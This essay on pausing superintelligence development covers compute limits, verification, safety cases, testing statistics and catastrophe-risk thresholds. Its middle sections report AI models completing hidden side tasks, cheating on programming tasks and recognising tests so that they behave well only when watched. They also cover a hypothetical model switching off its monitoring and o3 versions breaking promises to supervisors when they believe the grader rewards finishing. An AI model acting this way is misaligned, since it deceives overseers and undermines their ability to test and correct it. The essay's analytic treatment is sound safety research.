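### How a limit on computing power wears out

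Accurate measurement does not keep a limit effective if developers learn to do more with the same computing power. If methods become a times as efficient each year, then after t years a fixed limit permits what once took

aᵗ

times as much computing power. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the figure after two years is 3² = 9.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI and its academic collaborators estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, before AI did much of the research. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. METR judged that Anthropic is now improving its models at about twice the old rate. If methods are also improving twice as fast, the halving time is now about four months.

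| Halving time | Gain in efficiency per year | After two years, a fixed limit permits what once took |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times the computing power |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |

The halving time also determines how often governments have to revise the limit. To keep it from ever permitting more than twice what they intended, they have to halve it every eight months on the central estimate and every four months on the fastest. Negotiators rarely amend treaties that quickly. They could instead agree that the limit falls automatically, by about 8% a month if the halving time is eight months, and let a technical panel adjust the rate. The panel would need to know how fast methods are improving, but companies have good commercial reasons to hide this.

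A limit on growth has the same weakness. If governments let the computing power in the largest training runs double each year while methods become 2.8 times as efficient, effective computing power grows 5.7-fold a year. To hold that growth to a doubling, they would have to cut the actual computing power by 29% a year.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. If the computing power needed for a training run halves every eight months, a run that needs 8,000 chips for three months today would need 1,000 in two years and 125 in four, even if chips did not improve. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Within a few years, inspectors might have to watch many ordinary data centres as well as a few very large ones.

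### Could a large violation stay hidden?

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verifying an agreement. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: features built into chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually be confident of detecting violations. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 98%. With only the last three layers, which need the least preparation, it would be 88%. The real figure for those three could be much lower, because a government that keeps its staff silent weakens all three.

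*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives more weight to the difficulties. Better methods let smaller data centres do more, and developers can combine computing power from several places, so inspectors can't ignore every site that looks too small. Limiting the speed of connections between chips might let a data centre serve customers but not train large models. The paper describes this as promising but lists many drawbacks. Some of the proposed checks also depend on how developers build language models today, and would stop working if that changed.

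The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues do not promise to detect small projects, and they expect that people could get around the hardware checks until engineers make substantial progress. The main question is whether a small project could build a superintelligence. As long as the most capable models need huge data centres, inspectors can concentrate on a few hundred places. If a team could build one with a hundred chips, no method described here would reliably find that team.

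Secret large sites are a more immediate concern. If the world has 10 million advanced AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the other 100,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Records therefore have to cover almost every chip, but countries may have bought many of theirs before any register existed. However, running 100,000 chips takes a lot of electricity and many people, which intelligence agencies could detect.

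An agreement can work even if inspectors take months to find a violation. If they have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have a 74% chance of finding it within six months and a 93% chance within a year. That may be enough if the project needs two years to produce something dangerous, because other countries would have time to respond. It would not be enough if the project needed only three months, because inspectors would have just a 49% chance of finding it in that time. Faster AI research therefore weakens an agreement even if inspectors work as well as before.

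Governments could already use informants, interviews and intelligence to check that others have halted the largest training runs, though with limited confidence. They would need people inside each company to check a waiting period for new models, and they have no good way to check a ban on research into better methods. Better hardware would help with the first two, but engineers must build and test it before an agreement can rely on it. If that takes three years and governments start work only after deciding to slow down, they will have to depend on people's willingness to talk for the first three years of the agreement.

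## Judging when the problem is solved well enough to go on

Inspectors can confirm that developers are keeping to a delay, but somebody has to decide when it should end. If the rule is too easy, developers will launch a dangerous system with official approval. If it is too hard, the delay will turn into a ban. There are four main proposals:

| Rule | Who decides | What would satisfy it | How developers could satisfy it in name only | What could make it impossible |
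|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof or theory of control | Mathematicians and computer scientists | A proof that the system cannot cause certain harms | Prove something narrower than safety | Nobody can define harm precisely enough |
| A safety case | Outside reviewers | An argument that survives their criticism | Choose friendly reviewers or withhold evidence | Reviewers can always ask for more |
| A limit on the catastrophe probability | Whoever makes the estimate | An estimate below an agreed number | Choose optimistic estimators | Some experts will always give a high number |
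| Scientific agreement and public support | Scientists and the public | Surveys or votes | Choose which scientists count | Some people reject superintelligence however safe it is |

Frontier developers already write something close to safety cases, so there is evidence of how well that rule works.

### What a proof would have to cover

In 2024 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote that proving a system safe would require a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system causes only those effects. A computer can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the model and the statement are right. Asimov's first law failed because nobody could say exactly what counts as harm, and stating which effects are acceptable is difficult for the same reason. Developers could instead prove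 something narrower, such as that a system never sends data over its network connection, but Bostrom's machine that turns its own circuits into a radio would meet that condition and still get a message out.

Some prominent people ask for roughly this level of certainty. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Jon Wolfsthal, who has worked on the US National Security Council, wants developers to withhold the technology until they know it cannot escape human control. Taken literally, this standard would have stopped most technologies, since no engineer knows for certain that a bridge will stand.

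A theory can help without being a full proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on a training method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. If honesty is the winning strategy in such debates, researchers have a reason beyond test results to expect honest answers. They would still have to show that the real system had learned to debate as the theory assumes.

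### A safety case for Claude Opus 4.6

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, is a detailed example. Its main claim is that the risk of the model Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". It leaves out harm that people cause by misusing the model. Four claims support the conclusion:

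1. Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. People had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of such goals.
2. Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found none. It used simulated scenarios, studied the model's internal workings and monitored its early use.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. When Anthropic told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task, it succeeded 18% of the time.
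4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm while Anthropic monitors it. In a survey of 16 employees, nobody's final answer was that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months.

Anthropic goes through eight routes to catastrophe, such as the model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors, and argues that each adds little risk.

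The weakest step is the claim that the model could not hide its goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed or mostly agreed with the other three claims but marked this one "Uncertain". METR expected that the model could recognise artificial scenarios. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In METR's tests on one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This also makes the second claim less certain, because a search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the model could not have hidden what Anthropic was looking for.

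The staff survey is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the 16 employees first said the model was likely to become able to replace a junior researcher, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a superintelligence would need to decide before such evidence existed. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Because reviewers can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it, a rule should require them to assess both.

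Anthropic published the February safety case after it launched Opus 4.6, so the document did not decide whether the model would be released. It also had no pass mark. When Anthropic piloted this kind of document in 2025, it said it was not arguing that it had achieved a particular level of risk set in advance. A safety case that ended a delay would need such a level, as well as reviewers with the power to refuse permission to proceed, which METR did not have. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it only had METR reword one minor point.

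*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from practice in long-standing safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, including after it has been approved for launch. This matters because new evidence can lower a developer's confidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A rule for ending a delay therefore also needs a rule for resuming it.

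### How much testing can show

Even perfect test results leave some risk. If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives it a 5% chance of passing them all is found from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

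A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is still high for a system that people use constantly. If the system makes a million risky decisions, it can be expected to fail 100 times. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1%, the rate would have to be below 1 in 100 million, and showing that takes 300 million trials. If each trial takes an hour and costs $4, the hourly cost of Chen and colleagues' research agents, the trials would cost $1.2 billion. Anthropic spent about eight times as much on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A frontier developer could afford the trials, but the formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

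Running 1,000 scenarios 30 times each does not amount to 30,000 independent trials, because a flaw that none of the scenarios touches will never appear. A model that recognises tests causes more trouble. If it recognises a share q of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the rest provide evidence, and the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 / (n(1 − q))

With 30,000 trials and no failures, this gives:

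| Share of tests the model recognises | Trials that count | Upper limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 1 in 10 |

Testers do not know q, so they cannot tell which row applies. In its February report, Anthropic called models' ability to recognize tests the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Anthropic tried to suppress the internal activity that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, and based some scenarios on real work at the company. It judged the problem manageable for Opus 4.6 but expected it to remain a significant challenge for later models.

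Results from a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one either. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 1 of every 1,000 tasks but has the skill to succeed in only 1 of every 100 attempts. Testers who count successes will probably see none in 30,000 tasks. A successor that tries equally often but always succeeds would switch off its monitoring about 30 times in 30,000 tasks. Testers can reduce this problem by counting attempts, as long as the model does not hide them.

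Anthropic acknowledges that its argument from earlier models cannot show that all future ones will be safe. The argument works only when the new model closely resembles one that people have already used widely. METR thought even the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was too large for strong reassurance, and the step to a superintelligence would be much larger.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

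During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believes about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

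The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leaders want the task finished. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then tested both copies on a programming task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training.

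| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that honesty earned a high score, it broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. When it believed the opposite, it broke its promise 87% of the time. A safety test that the model recognises is likely to make it believe that honesty earns a high score, so reviewers relying on such a test would prefer the late version.

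Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leaders or invented EU laws. Its behaviour changed much less when those three disagreed with one another, so later versions had not simply become better at absorbing whatever the documents claimed. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please a particular party, the method mostly identified that party, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

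The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Because these versions had no safety training, the figures do not show how often the released o3 or later models would break a promise. Training on the fake documents might also have changed the models in other ways. But the study shows that a model can do better on an honesty test while becoming less reliably honest. Safety training might correct this, or it might teach the model more about what graders like.

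### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

A numerical limit would at least give developers a clear target. Nuclear engineers have aimed to keep the risk of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. They can estimate this risk from the failure records of pumps, valves and other parts. Superintelligence has no such records, so a limit would have to rely on judgement.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated), the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction at about one in six, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points. The paper's scenario for the AI researcher Yann LeCun has a risk of about 0.01% or less, while the computer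 scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 99%. On these figures, if the highest acceptable risk were 1%, LeCun would see no reason to begin a delay, and Yampolskiy would see no reason to end one.

The choice of experts could therefore decide the result. Suppose five panel members estimate the risk at 0.01%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 25%. The median is 3%, so the system fails. If someone who says 0.5% replaces the member who said 25%, the median falls to 0.5% and the same system passes.

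Estimates can also change quickly without new experimental evidence. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 89 people gave estimates before and after the discussion. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees were self-selected and unusually worried to begin with, but a legal limit should not depend on whichever discussion the panel attended most recently.

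A risk limit also has to cover more than one launch. If each new generation is allowed a 1% risk and Anthropic's 14-day wait permits 26 generations a year, the total risk for the year could reach 23%.

People who agree on how large the risk is may still disagree about how much of it to accept. Bostrom's balance point for people alive now ranged from 4.6% to 69%, depending on the speed of safety research, while Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 1% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how the planner values lives, including those of people not yet born, and testing an AI system cannot determine how to value them.

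Surveys of researchers rarely ask what level of risk they would accept. In a 2025 survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but they could mean very different things by "acceptable".

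Researchers also differ over whether extinction is the main concern. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them and concluded, in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that existential risk was generally not their biggest worry about AI. By contrast, 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

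### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". It uses these conditions instead of a numerical threshold. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's, so the ban would begin earlier.

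The two conditions serve different purposes, since scientists can judge whether a method of control works and the public can decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Giving the public that decision partly meets Häggström's demand for consent, which the other three rules leave out.

The Statement does not specify how large a consensus must be or who counts as a scientist. If "broad" means 90% of AI researchers, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place forever. If it means 60% of researchers chosen by AI companies, the companies could easily get the ban lifted. The signatories may also want different things. According to Hardin, Russell regards the Statement as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, whereas the actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence at all. Better evidence of safety could persuade Russell to support lifting the ban,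 but probably not Fry.

The public seems to favour waiting. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Someone can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, so Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result when he concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll also covers only one country, though everyone would bear the risk.

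Public opinion could change in either direction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people were alarmed in September 2026 to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe. If AI helped discover a cure for a common cancer, people might become more willing to accept such odds. A government that wanted to end the delay could wait to hold its poll until a favourable month, unless the rule required support to last for several years.

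### Ending too early and never ending

If a delay ends too early and the system escapes control, everyone may die, including people who had no say in the decision. If the delay never ends, the loss falls mainly on people now ill or old whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. Future generations would lose their existence in the first case and perhaps a much better life in the second.

The people who decide feel these losses unequally. A company that launches early collects the profits and bears only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has reason to accept weak evidence. An official who approves a dangerous system risks being blamed for the harm, but few people will blame an official for deaths from diseases that nobody could yet cure, so officials have reason to keep asking for more evidence. Leaving the decision to companies is therefore likely to end the delay too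 early, while leaving it to cautious officials may mean the delay never ends.

Even a strict rule can let an unsafe system through if a developer can keep trying. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve an unsafe system 5% of the time, and a developer submits one every year until it passes. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that an unsafe system is approved within ten years is about 40%. Reviewers can reduce this risk by counting earlier failures as evidence and requiring the developer to explain what it has changed.

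Governments may be more willing to stop a release than to set a standard for allowing one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models lasted less than three weeks. A pause in developing superintelligence could last for years, and developers would need to know from the start what they had to show to resume.

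Governments could combine the rules to reduce both errors. Before the delay began, they could set a maximum acceptable risk, name reviewers whom developers do not pay, and set dates for reviewing the evidence, some of which could come from embedded evaluators. On each date the reviewers would have to publish either an approval or a list of what was missing, much as each test result in Bostrom's policy determines whether to launch or keep working. These reviews would make it harder to prolong the delay out of habit. They would not help if researchers had no test that a deceptive system would fail, because nobody could then supply the missing evidence.
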